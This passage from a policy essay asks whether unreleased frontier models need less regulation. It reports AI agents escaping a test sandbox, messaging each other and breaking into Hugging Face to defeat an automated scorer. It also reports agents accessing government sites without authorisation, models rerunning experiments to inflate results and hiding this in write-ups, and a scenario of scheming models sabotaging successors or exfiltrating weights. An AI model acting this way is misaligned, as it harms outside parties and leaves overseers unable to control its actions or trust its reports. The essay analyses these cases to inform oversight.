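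The formula also treats every month alike, which is unrealistic. The risk could rise as attackers get better tools. Hacktron's chief technology officer described the team to the Wall Street Journal as ordinary people with AI subscriptions, and a security expert who reviewed their work said that until last year only a few thousand people could find such flaws, according to 张. If AI gives more people professional skills, security that was adequate for a model in 2024 may not be adequate for the same model in 2027. On the other hand, a model becomes less attractive to steal as others overtake it, and once anyone can download an equally strong one, a theft adds little danger. The early months, when a model is well ahead of what the public can use, probably matter most, and that is also when a developer is most likely to keep it internal.

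### Released models face theft too

A defender of lighter rules for unreleased models can reply that closed models on the market can be stolen too. Customers who buy access never receive the weights, which stay in data centres that a thief could also attack. On this view, legislators worried about theft should require good security for every powerful model, whether or not it has been released.

In some respects, an unreleased model should be easier to protect. RAND notes that customers expect a commercial model to be available online at all hours, which limits how far a company can isolate it. When nobody is using the weights, a company can store them on a network with no outside connection, as RAND recommends for Security Level 5 (SL5). METR acknowledges that hiding a model's existence or abilities also gives it some protection, though developers lose part of that protection when they publish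 charts of their internal models.

Released models, unlike unreleased ones, are also exposed to distillation, which RAND counts as a way of stealing a model. In September 2026, US agencies accused six China-based firms of using large-scale distillation to copy abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

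These advantages are greatest for a model in storage and shrink once a company starts using it. Staff who write software or run experiments with the model need it on networked machines. Researchers who retrain it or study its internals may need closer access to the weights than any paying customer gets. Isolation would slow this work, so a company that keeps a model for its own research has a strong reason not to isolate it.

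An unreleased model may also be a more tempting target for thieves, because theft may be the only way for an outsider to use it. Anyone can buy access to a released model, so stealing one mainly lets the thief use it without filters or monitoring. A successful theft of an unreleased model would remove the access restriction on which the company had based its case that the risk was contained.

On balance, the risk of theft does not justify treating unreleased models more strictly than closed models on sale, but it is a reason not to exempt them. The AI Act requires companies to protect the weights of models with systemic risk. A company that asks to be excused from this requirement would have to show that theft is much less likely or much less harmful in its case, and planning not to sell the model does not show either.

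The case for securing model weights also supports some duty to test the model. RAND expects the right level of protection to depend on how dangerous a model is, and a company that hasn't tested its model can't know whether stopping ordinary criminals is enough. RAND suggests that stronger measures could apply by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed.

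## Effects of internal use, above all in AI research

Even if nobody ever steals the 3 × 10^25 model and it never acts on anyone else's systems, the company's staff may use it to build a stronger one, and people outside would feel the effects. Yet the company could still deny "outside access", even in the wider sense, and by the first step of its argument the model should pose no large-scale risk.

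### How internal research affects outsiders

A developer improves its models by using more compute and by finding better methods. A capable model can help with the methods by writing the code for experiments, running them on the company's chips, analysing the results, and generating or selecting training data for its successor. Stix and colleagues describe AI researchers as the scarcest and most valuable labour in an AI company, so a developer has good reason to use its best model for this work first.

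Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the resulting feedback loop into three stages. A more capable model does more research work. That work adds to the total research effort, which also depends on how much compute the company has for experiments. More effort produces a more capable model. The loop can weaken at any stage. If a company already has more ideas than it has the compute to test, extra labour adds little, and if researchers make the easiest discoveries first, each improvement takes more work than the last. Davidson thinks it "could go either way" whether progress would keep accelerating on a fixed supply of compute. Even if it didn't, Davidson expects progress to become two to three times faster once AI can do all the research.

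Faster progress widens the gap between the models a company has and the ones the public knows about. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best models' scores have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a company that holds each model for six months before release is about 7 points ahead of its public products. If its rate of progress doubles to 28 points a year and the delay stays the same, the gap grows to 14 points. To keep the gap at 7 points, the company would have to release each model within three months.

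The wider the gap, the less time outsiders have to prepare. In METR's example, people who don't know that image generators can produce photorealistic fakes are easier to fool than people who know to be suspicious of the pictures they see. Similarly, a bank can prepare for AI-assisted hacking only if it has some idea how good the hacking has become.

In January 2025 METR argued that testing a model just before release comes too late to prevent harm from internal use, because staff may already have used the model for months. METR wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it and, at a minimum, to test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use. It still considers tests before release likely to be necessary. The argument rests mostly on the order of events, so it holds even if internal use is unlikely to cause serious harm, though that likelihood affects how much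 testing is justified.

### Loss of control and concentration of power

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues focused on two ways internal deployment could go badly wrong. In one, a company has a "scheming" model, which covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Without realizing this, the company uses the model for AI research, perhaps even in place of its safety researchers. The model gains access to computing power and other resources and helps shape its successor. By then, the staff who should notice the problem may be relying on the model's own work to look for it. METR adds that such a model could sabotage further research or try to copy its weights to machines outside the company.

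Nobody has shown that this is happening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. Stix and colleagues wrote about highly advanced systems, most of which did not exist when they published.

The other scenario could happen even if the model does exactly what the company wants. A leading developer uses its models to extend its lead, in what Stix and colleagues call a "winner takes all" dynamic. They expect companies may then cut back on releases to protect their lead. If one company's research accelerated sharply, the company could accumulate economic and political power without outsiders noticing. Stix and colleagues fear that this would eventually disrupt democratic institutions.

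So far OpenAI and Anthropic have kept selling strong models, which is some evidence against the prediction that companies will cut back on selling them. But a company can still have a large advantage over customers who use the same model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do.

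METR notes that individual employees may also misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons, and doubts that society wants a few people to decide in secret how to use very powerful AI. Someone planning a large fraud, for example, normally needs help from colleagues, who may refuse or report it, but a helpful-only model would not refuse. As with theft by insiders, keeping the model from the public does not reduce this risk.

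### How much faster research has become

The most direct evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. The team compared how fast Anthropic's models had improved before and after October 2025, using the company's own version of the Epoch index.

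METR estimated that the scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this figure substantially uncertain.

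Part of this acceleration is visible only in unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, in an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

If overall progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than that, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Let s be the yearly growth in capability that comes from better methods and c the growth that comes from more training compute, both on a logarithmic scale so that they add up. If total growth doubles and c stays the same, growth from methods has to rise from s to 2s + c, which is a speed-up of

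(2s + c) / s = 2 + c/s

The figure is 2.5 if methods originally contributed twice as much as compute, and 3 if they contributed equally. Cotra also gets 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2–3 because both the doubling and AI's share in it are uncertain.

Research takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so that research output is proportional to √(L × E), where L is labour and E is experiment compute. If E grows no faster than before, doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the final estimate to about ten because the remaining ideas get harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times from using internal models.

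Both figures are uncertain. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and Cotra's result depends heavily on the assumption about labour and experiments. If labour counted for only a third of research output, the same method would give between 8 and 27, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

Outsiders can't check METR's conclusions properly either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR itself lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

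The public may know little in the meantime. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version Anthropic called it plausible that the speed-up was more than twofold, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. A doubling matters because it is a risk threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

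### Time horizons and pretraining loss

METR also measures the time horizons of public models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

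The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than their values in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

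Models do worse on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a test in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of them useful. Research depends on judgements that are similarly hard to check, such as which experiment is worth running.

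OpenAI's data on pretraining loss seem at first to show a much larger acceleration. Pachocki (2026) published the figures for the company's raw models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to 13 of these models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, using scores on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. The ratio could be from four to ten depending on how METR fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

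AI-assisted research is only one possible cause. In the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it solved that problem, it could apply two years of human research and a backlog of unused compute almost at once. gw calls this the null hypothesis against which other explanations should be tested, but doesn't insist that it is what happened.

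Loss is also a poor guide to what finished models can do. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came after pretraining. Techkoll reports that METR found no matching break in 2026 in either the Epoch index or its own. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use a longer answer to work through a problem. The loss data support the claim that pretraining has improved quickly, but they are weak evidence of how much of the work AI did.

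### Research without human direction

Two experiments tested whether AI agents can carry out a research project by themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one by Epoch AI. The researchers chose a recent human-developed training method, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and looked for models that had never seen the paper describing it. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of chip time, but no internet access, and asked them to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing baseline.

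Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its technique slowed training. After the researchers adjusted for the slowdown, the figure was 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved 2%, which is effectively no improvement.

Both models also inflated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and the transcripts show that they recognised this would be misleading. Sol's write-up didn't mention the reruns. Owen and Bye can't tell how far this was intentional, and it falls well short of the scheming that Stix and colleagues describe. But staff who accept a model's research report without checking it could still build the next model on a false result.

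Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions are too few to show how often agents would fail, but the pattern is similar to Epoch's. The agents could carry out experiments but did not produce research that experts accepted.

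### Where the evidence agrees and conflicts

These failures don't rule out a doubling of progress at Anthropic. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. If people choose the questions and check the answers, models can still save them a lot of time on the work in between. Together, the studies suggest that AI now does much of the checkable work in AI research, while humans still supply most of the judgement.

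Sources disagree about how large the acceleration is and what caused it. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread that is still running, offers a rival explanation for Anthropic's figures. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models in 2024, before coding agents were strong enough to be the cause. Anthropic's progress doubled only in late 2025, perhaps because it got the same one-off gain later. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025 but thinks AI is mainly responsible for the pace now. The public can't judge between these accounts because METR's reasons are redacted.

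The speed-up may also be narrower than a single index suggests. Epoch AI found acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that the speed-up may be smaller on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

Even at the low estimate of 1.4, a company that holds a model for six months hides more than eight months of progress, at the old pace, from outsiders. The uncertainty also makes little difference to the value of non-release for a model that does a lot of research. In the earlier invented example, internal research accounted for €35 million of the €100 million in expected harm from Model B. If the true figure were €5 million, keeping the model unreleased would remove 13% of the total harm, and if it were €350 million, 2%. The result would be different for a model in storage, because it would not be speeding up research.

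### When the outputs leave the company

A company can also keep a model internal and publish its output. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mathematicians anywhere could use the results without access to the model, but they could also rely on its mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error.

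The attack on HAWK had a more immediate effect, as HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published the attack. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and experts had reviewed it for two years. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how one researcher working with Claude Mythos Preview found the attack, which effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours of the model's time and about $100,000 in usage costs.

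Here the effect was beneficial, because HAWK's designers learned of the weakness before anyone had deployed HAWK. If banks had already been using it, criminals could have used the same attack with only a description of the method. Röttger and colleagues count only direct users, so an internal model has almost no reach by their measure, however many people its outputs affect.

People handle the model's outputs before they are used, which gives the company a chance to check them or hold them back. This pathway is therefore easier to control than theft, but the risk also depends partly on the company's judgement about what to publish, sell or keep for itself.

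### Does the harm belong to the later model?

The company could reply that faster research is a benefit. The HAWK result made future signatures safer, and the same methods might produce medicines or cheaper energy. The company might add that if research also leads to a dangerous model, that later model does the harm. Regulators can apply the threshold to it when it arrives, and imposing duties on the earlier model as well would count the same risk twice.

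The point about benefits is sound, but it doesn't show that the company should be free of duties, because a developer can usually test and secure a model and still use it for research. AI developers themselves also don't treat faster AI research as purely good. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI systems building their own successors, and Pachocki wants companies to agree on safety standards for the pace of progress.

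The argument about double counting is stronger. If a successor causes harm only after its release, and regulators have had a proper chance to examine it, most of the responsibility seems to lie with the successor. But misuse by staff, harmful outputs and lost time to prepare all arise while the company is using the earlier model. And if that model sabotaged its successor's training, the best place to look for evidence would be the earlier model's behaviour.

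The later model may also escape the duties that the company says will apply to it. The company could keep that model internal too and give the same reply again. Better methods could also keep it from exceeding the European compute threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that they cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After one year, a model as capable as the company's 3 × 10^25 FLOP model would take only 10^25 FLOP to train, so it would not exceed the threshold. If AI doubled the pace of research, this would take six months. The Commission could still designate such a model on other grounds, but it would first have to know that the model existed.

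## Unreleased models that act on outside systems

In the cases so far, an unreleased model had effects outside the company because a thief copied its weights or staff published what it had produced. A model that runs as an agent, choosing and carrying out actions with software tools, may have such effects without anyone's help. The company with the 3 × 10^25 model can deny that there is "outside access" in the wider sense only if its model cannot act on systems that belong to others. It would probably point to the isolated environment in which the model runs, but OpenAI had such an environment too.

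### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, a computing environment with no direct connection to the internet. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

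Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data and credentials for several of the company's systems. On the way, they took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used other people's accounts on several services.

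Agents running a single research model did most of this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells. That comparison gives no compute figure, so it doesn't establish that the model was above 10^25 FLOP. Only a small number of staff used the model, for internal research, and OpenAI never meant to release it. OpenAI (2026) called it a "pre-release model" when first announcing the incident on 21 July, and explained a week later that it was an internal prototype. A rule based on release plans might treat a pre-release model and an internal prototype differently, though the damage to Hugging Face was the same either way.

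OpenAI asked two outside research groups to investigate the agents' behaviour. Redwood Research and METR (2026) report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

No human directed the attack. OpenAI first said that the models attacked Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test. METR and Redwood told Forlini (2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*) that the agents could already produce answers by cheating and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept those answers. The effort was useless because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

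The first argument for lighter treatment assumed that large-scale harm needs many users or one malicious user. Here the users were a few researchers running a routine test, and the agents did damage because they pursued a narrow task by any means they could find.

### The warnings in May and June

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) also reports that OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble about six weeks before the break-in.

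| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of this, but the work continued |
| 27 June | Probed the research network | On-call staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that they need not stop it |
| 4–5 July | Caused an outage in an internal service they had taken over | Staff rebuilt the service, closed the known gaps and resumed testing on 7 July |
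| 8 July | Reached the internet again | Staff did not intervene |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Staff did not know that OpenAI's models were responsible |
| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure | A security alert led staff to investigate and begin stopping the tests |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own models were involved. If a regulator had asked on 12 July whether the research model was contained, OpenAI could have wrongly said yes in good faith.

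OpenAI accepts that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. METR and Redwood examined only the events of 7 to 13 July, so the account of the earlier warnings depends on OpenAI. The company has little reason to exaggerate warnings it missed, though it may not have found them all.

By 23 July OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work with the research model's family and locked the weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. It also encrypted the model and removed researchers' access to it. Yet on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family, which staff had only just identified. OpenAI needed several days to find every running version even in an emergency, so it is doubtful that an ordinary declaration to a regulator would cover them all.

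### Why testing was no protection

In July, OpenAI ran models only for a test, but the test's conditions added to the danger. To find out the most the models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that block risky hacking requests in its public products. It also let some agents reason for far longer than those products allow. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages.

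OpenAI later repeated the test with the standing instructions and surrounding software of its public product. The models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some settings. The result is preliminary and comes from the company's own experiments on one set of tasks, but it suggests that a model's behaviour can depend heavily on safeguards that a developer applies only to its products.

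The number of users is a poor guide to the number of incidents when a company runs internal copies of a model with fewer safeguards. Suppose the safeguards reduce the chance that one run leads to a break-in from p to p/100. A company that makes n runs without them can then expect np break-ins, and a public product with the safeguards would need 100n runs on similar tasks to produce as many. The real ratio could be very different, because ordinary customers rarely set tasks like these.

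Developers need to run some tests with filters off. A test of a filtered model partly measures the filter, and developers need to know what a thief could do with the model after removing the filter. The AI Act also requires adversarial testing of models with systemic risk. Developers therefore need both the tests and strong isolation for them, whether or not they plan a release.

### Harm to people who never chose the model

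A company that pays to use a model can limit what the model may access and can cancel the contract. Hugging Face had neither option with OpenAI's research model. Its staff had to find and stop the intrusion and replace stolen credentials before anyone told them where the attack came from.

This weakens the analogy with a manufacturer that makes something for its own use. OpenAI's model harmed the company itself, and Sabin reports that agents read 956 secrets stored in its systems. But the model also harmed outsiders, who got no benefit from the research.

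Hugging Face was not the only outsider affected. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for models that accessed Australian government websites, including a Medicare data portal, without authorisation in June, during internal training and testing. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that the agents did not access individuals' medical records and that the government learned of the breaches almost three months after they happened.

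### The September pause

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and announced better security and monitoring on 18 August. On 20 September another agent got out of its sandbox during a test of searching for information. It didn't have permission to use the internet, but it sent questions to a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) identifies the model as an internal research model.

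OpenAI's monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, notes that this was the first such escape the company had reported since the August improvements and concludes that they were insufficient.

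Based on what OpenAI has disclosed, the September incident was much less serious than the one in July, because it involved sending questions to a chatbot rather than breaking into a company. However, Kahn reports that the research firm Transluce said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

### What follows for the claim of containment

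The Hugging Face incident is a counterexample to the company's argument whether "outside access" is meant narrowly or widely. In the narrow sense, which covers only people, OpenAI's research model had no outside access because all its users were staff. The second step of the argument was therefore true, but the first was false, because the model still harmed outsiders.

If access is taken in the wide sense, which includes the model acting on other people's systems, the first step is easier to defend, but the second was false once the agents reached the internet. OpenAI had designed the environment to be isolated and wrongly assumed that it was. When a developer says a model has no outside access, it is making a claim about how well its controls work, and someone has to test that claim.

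Keeping a model unreleased adds almost no support to that claim, because it doesn't limit the model's permissions or ensure that anybody is watching. OpenAI no longer considers internal work inherently low-risk, and accepts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that in-house development and testing get riskier as its models get stronger.

METR had reached a related conclusion in May, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). METR found that models inside four leading AI companies could already start small unauthorised deployments but would struggle to keep them hidden.

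### Was it one company's failure?

A developer with better security might object, with some justification, that these cases show only that OpenAI's isolation was poor, and that OpenAI has since tightened it. OpenAI took 11 days to notice suspicious activity after the agents regained internet access in July, but 15 minutes to flag the escape in September. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports a further restriction in October. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, adds that a central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

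But Sabin notes that Anthropic and Meta admitted after the July attack that their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release. In Meta's case, an independent testing company had set up the environment incorrectly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. Isolation can depend on a contractor as well as on the developer.

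OpenAI's improvements also need continual checking so that the company finds gaps before they harm anyone. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its new barriers. The findings include escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet, which suggests that a certificate of isolation issued for one model might not hold for a more capable successor.

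In an earlier episode, internal use worked as its defenders would hope. OpenAI gave staff limited access to a model that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and monitored it. OpenAI reports that staff noticed unwanted behaviour which its existing tests had missed, paused access, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access under continued monitoring. The model was internal in this case as in July, but here OpenAI was watching it closely enough to intervene. A developer could offer evidence of such control, perhaps in the safety cases that OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes.

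### The part played by a released model

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part in the July attack. One of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server, and others copied protected data. Its involvement is a good reason not to treat unreleased models as uniquely dangerous, but it doesn't justify treating them with less caution, since the attack did not depend on whether the public could use the model.

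The copies of GPT-5.6 Sol in the test also differed from the ones customers use, because OpenAI had reduced their safeguards. They were in effect internal versions of a released model. A rule that covered GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model would have missed the main participant. It is doubtful that the EU's duty to report serious incidents applied to the research model.

### Did the harm amount to systemic risk?

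The damage in July was serious for Hugging Face but limited for everyone else. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products. Nobody has reported deaths, failures of essential services or lasting disruption to the wider economy. Judged only by its actual effects, the incident probably falls short of the large-scale harm that the AI Act addresses.

But the Act's definition also covers foreseeable harm, and the incident makes worse outcomes easier to foresee. Many developers rely on Hugging Face for models and data, so a harmful change there could spread to firms that did not know OpenAI's research model existed. During the attack, an agent altered a private Hugging Face code repository and proposed a change to the main code, but the proposal was closed before it reached any product. Forlini mentions a bank or a hospital as a possible victim of a future breach.

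These possibilities do not prove that every model above the threshold poses systemic risk. A model without tools, or one with weak hacking skills, could not have done what OpenAI's did. But a developer cannot cite the modest damage in July as evidence that the danger is small, because neither the sandbox nor OpenAI's monitoring limited that damage.

### What one severe case shows about frequency

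One case is enough to refute the claim that an unreleased model cannot harm outsiders, but it is much weaker evidence of how often such harm occurs. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each tested models of this kind for a year (60 developer-months in all) and that one severe break-in resulted. A standard 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 0.04% to 9.3% a month, which is equivalent to one such incident per developer every 200 years at the low end and every eleven months at the high end.

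The 700 agents that joined the attack do not narrow this range much, because they shared discoveries and influenced one another. Their actions are closer to one event than to 700 independent ones.

The longer list of incidents is more informative but hard to turn into a rate. Kahn reports that OpenAI has acknowledged dozens of other cases in which agents under test took unauthorised actions on the internet. In October the company disclosed four more (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). It rated two of them critical, but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. Because of such delays, any count made today is probably too low.

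OpenAI also reviewed records of millions of runs to find these cases. A developer that searches less will report fewer incidents even if its models behave no better, so readers can't use the public totals to rank companies by safety. Even a very low rate per run can produce regular incidents. If one run in 100,000 led to an unauthorised action on an outside system, a company making a million runs a year could expect ten such actions.

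A regulator can reject the assumption that an unreleased model is contained without knowing exactly how often models escape. To decide how much isolation and monitoring to require, it would need a better estimate, based on how many runs each developer makes, which safeguards those runs use, and how thoroughly the developer looks for escapes.

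## Later release, limited release and models trained from an unreleased one

The company with the 3 × 10^25 model promised that nobody outside would ever use it. Theft or badly isolated agents can break that promise, and so can a change in the company's plans. The company might release the model, or give access to a few partners and later a few hundred. It might also keep the model internal and sell a smaller one trained on its outputs, which would not literally break the promise.

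### From internal use to launch

OpenAI spent six months with GPT-4 before launching it in 2023. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, think the internal period has since shortened. They cite three weeks of outside safety testing before GPT-5's launch, though OpenAI may have had the model for longer. The dates for Claude Mythos Preview are firmer. Anthropic's staff had an early version on 24 February 2026, and selected partners had the model six weeks later, on 7 April.

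Even a short head start can be valuable. Liberty (2026), in *Living One Model Ahead*, quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, as saying that GPT-6 Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available. Sottiaux also said that OpenAI had moved some plans forward by six months as a result. He posted this on social media in the week of the launch, so the six-month figure is more an impression than a measurement.

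Some insiders expect the internal period to lengthen again. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected models able to do AI research to stay internal, and only a fifth expected companies to release them publicly. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, points out that a launch requires work such as building filters and interfaces and dealing with cloud partners and lawyers. A company that wants the model for its own research needs to do little of this. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal permanently.

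So far, though, leading developers have usually released their best models within months, so a regulator who accepts a company's promise never to release one is expecting an exception. If the forecasts are right, such promises will become more believable, but only for models that companies keep for AI research, and keeping those unreleased removes the least risk.

### How access to Claude Mythos Preview widened

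Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations that maintain important software, through Project Glasswing, largely because of the model's hacking skills. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes terms that limited these organisations to defensive cybersecurity. Access then changed several times within the year.

| Date in 2026 | Who had access | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
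| 24 February | Anthropic's staff | Anthropic first spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment |
| 7 April | Roughly 50 partner organisations | Defensive cybersecurity only |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries, invited to join | Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements |
| 9 June | Partners could move to Mythos 5, and the public got Fable 5 | Fable 5 passes risky requests to a weaker model |
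| Mid-June | No users of Mythos 5 or Fable 5 | Anthropic suspended both after the US government imposed export controls |
| Late June | Over 100 US companies and agencies regained Mythos 5, then the public regained Fable 5 | The government relaxed the controls |
| November | Vetted organisations, using Mythos 5.2 | Security teams and life scientists can apply |

The partners were also customers. According to the AI vendor WaveSpeed, the price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once they had used up their initial credits. Google Cloud offered Mythos Preview to selected customers of its own in a "private preview".

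Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum got past the restrictions and into the model on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the programme. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says they were still using it regularly two weeks later, though not for cybersecurity. One of them was a contractor, which helped the group get in (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through an outside vendor's environment and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems (Tech Brew, 2026).

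These reports describe people using the model, not copying its weights, and Anthropic can cut off users it identifies. In June, it withdrew two models from everyone. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, explains that the government had banned foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using them. A developer that hosts its model can therefore withdraw access after a limited release, whereas Meta could not recall the leaked LLaMA weights. However, withdrawing access doesn't undo what people have already done with the model.

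Limited release also did a lot of good. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That success is a reason to widen access, and Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced cyber capabilities.

### When "unreleased" stops being accurate

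Anthropic's system card uses "release" inconsistently. It describes a decision to "release the model to a small number of partners", but a footnote a few pages later states that "the model has not been released".

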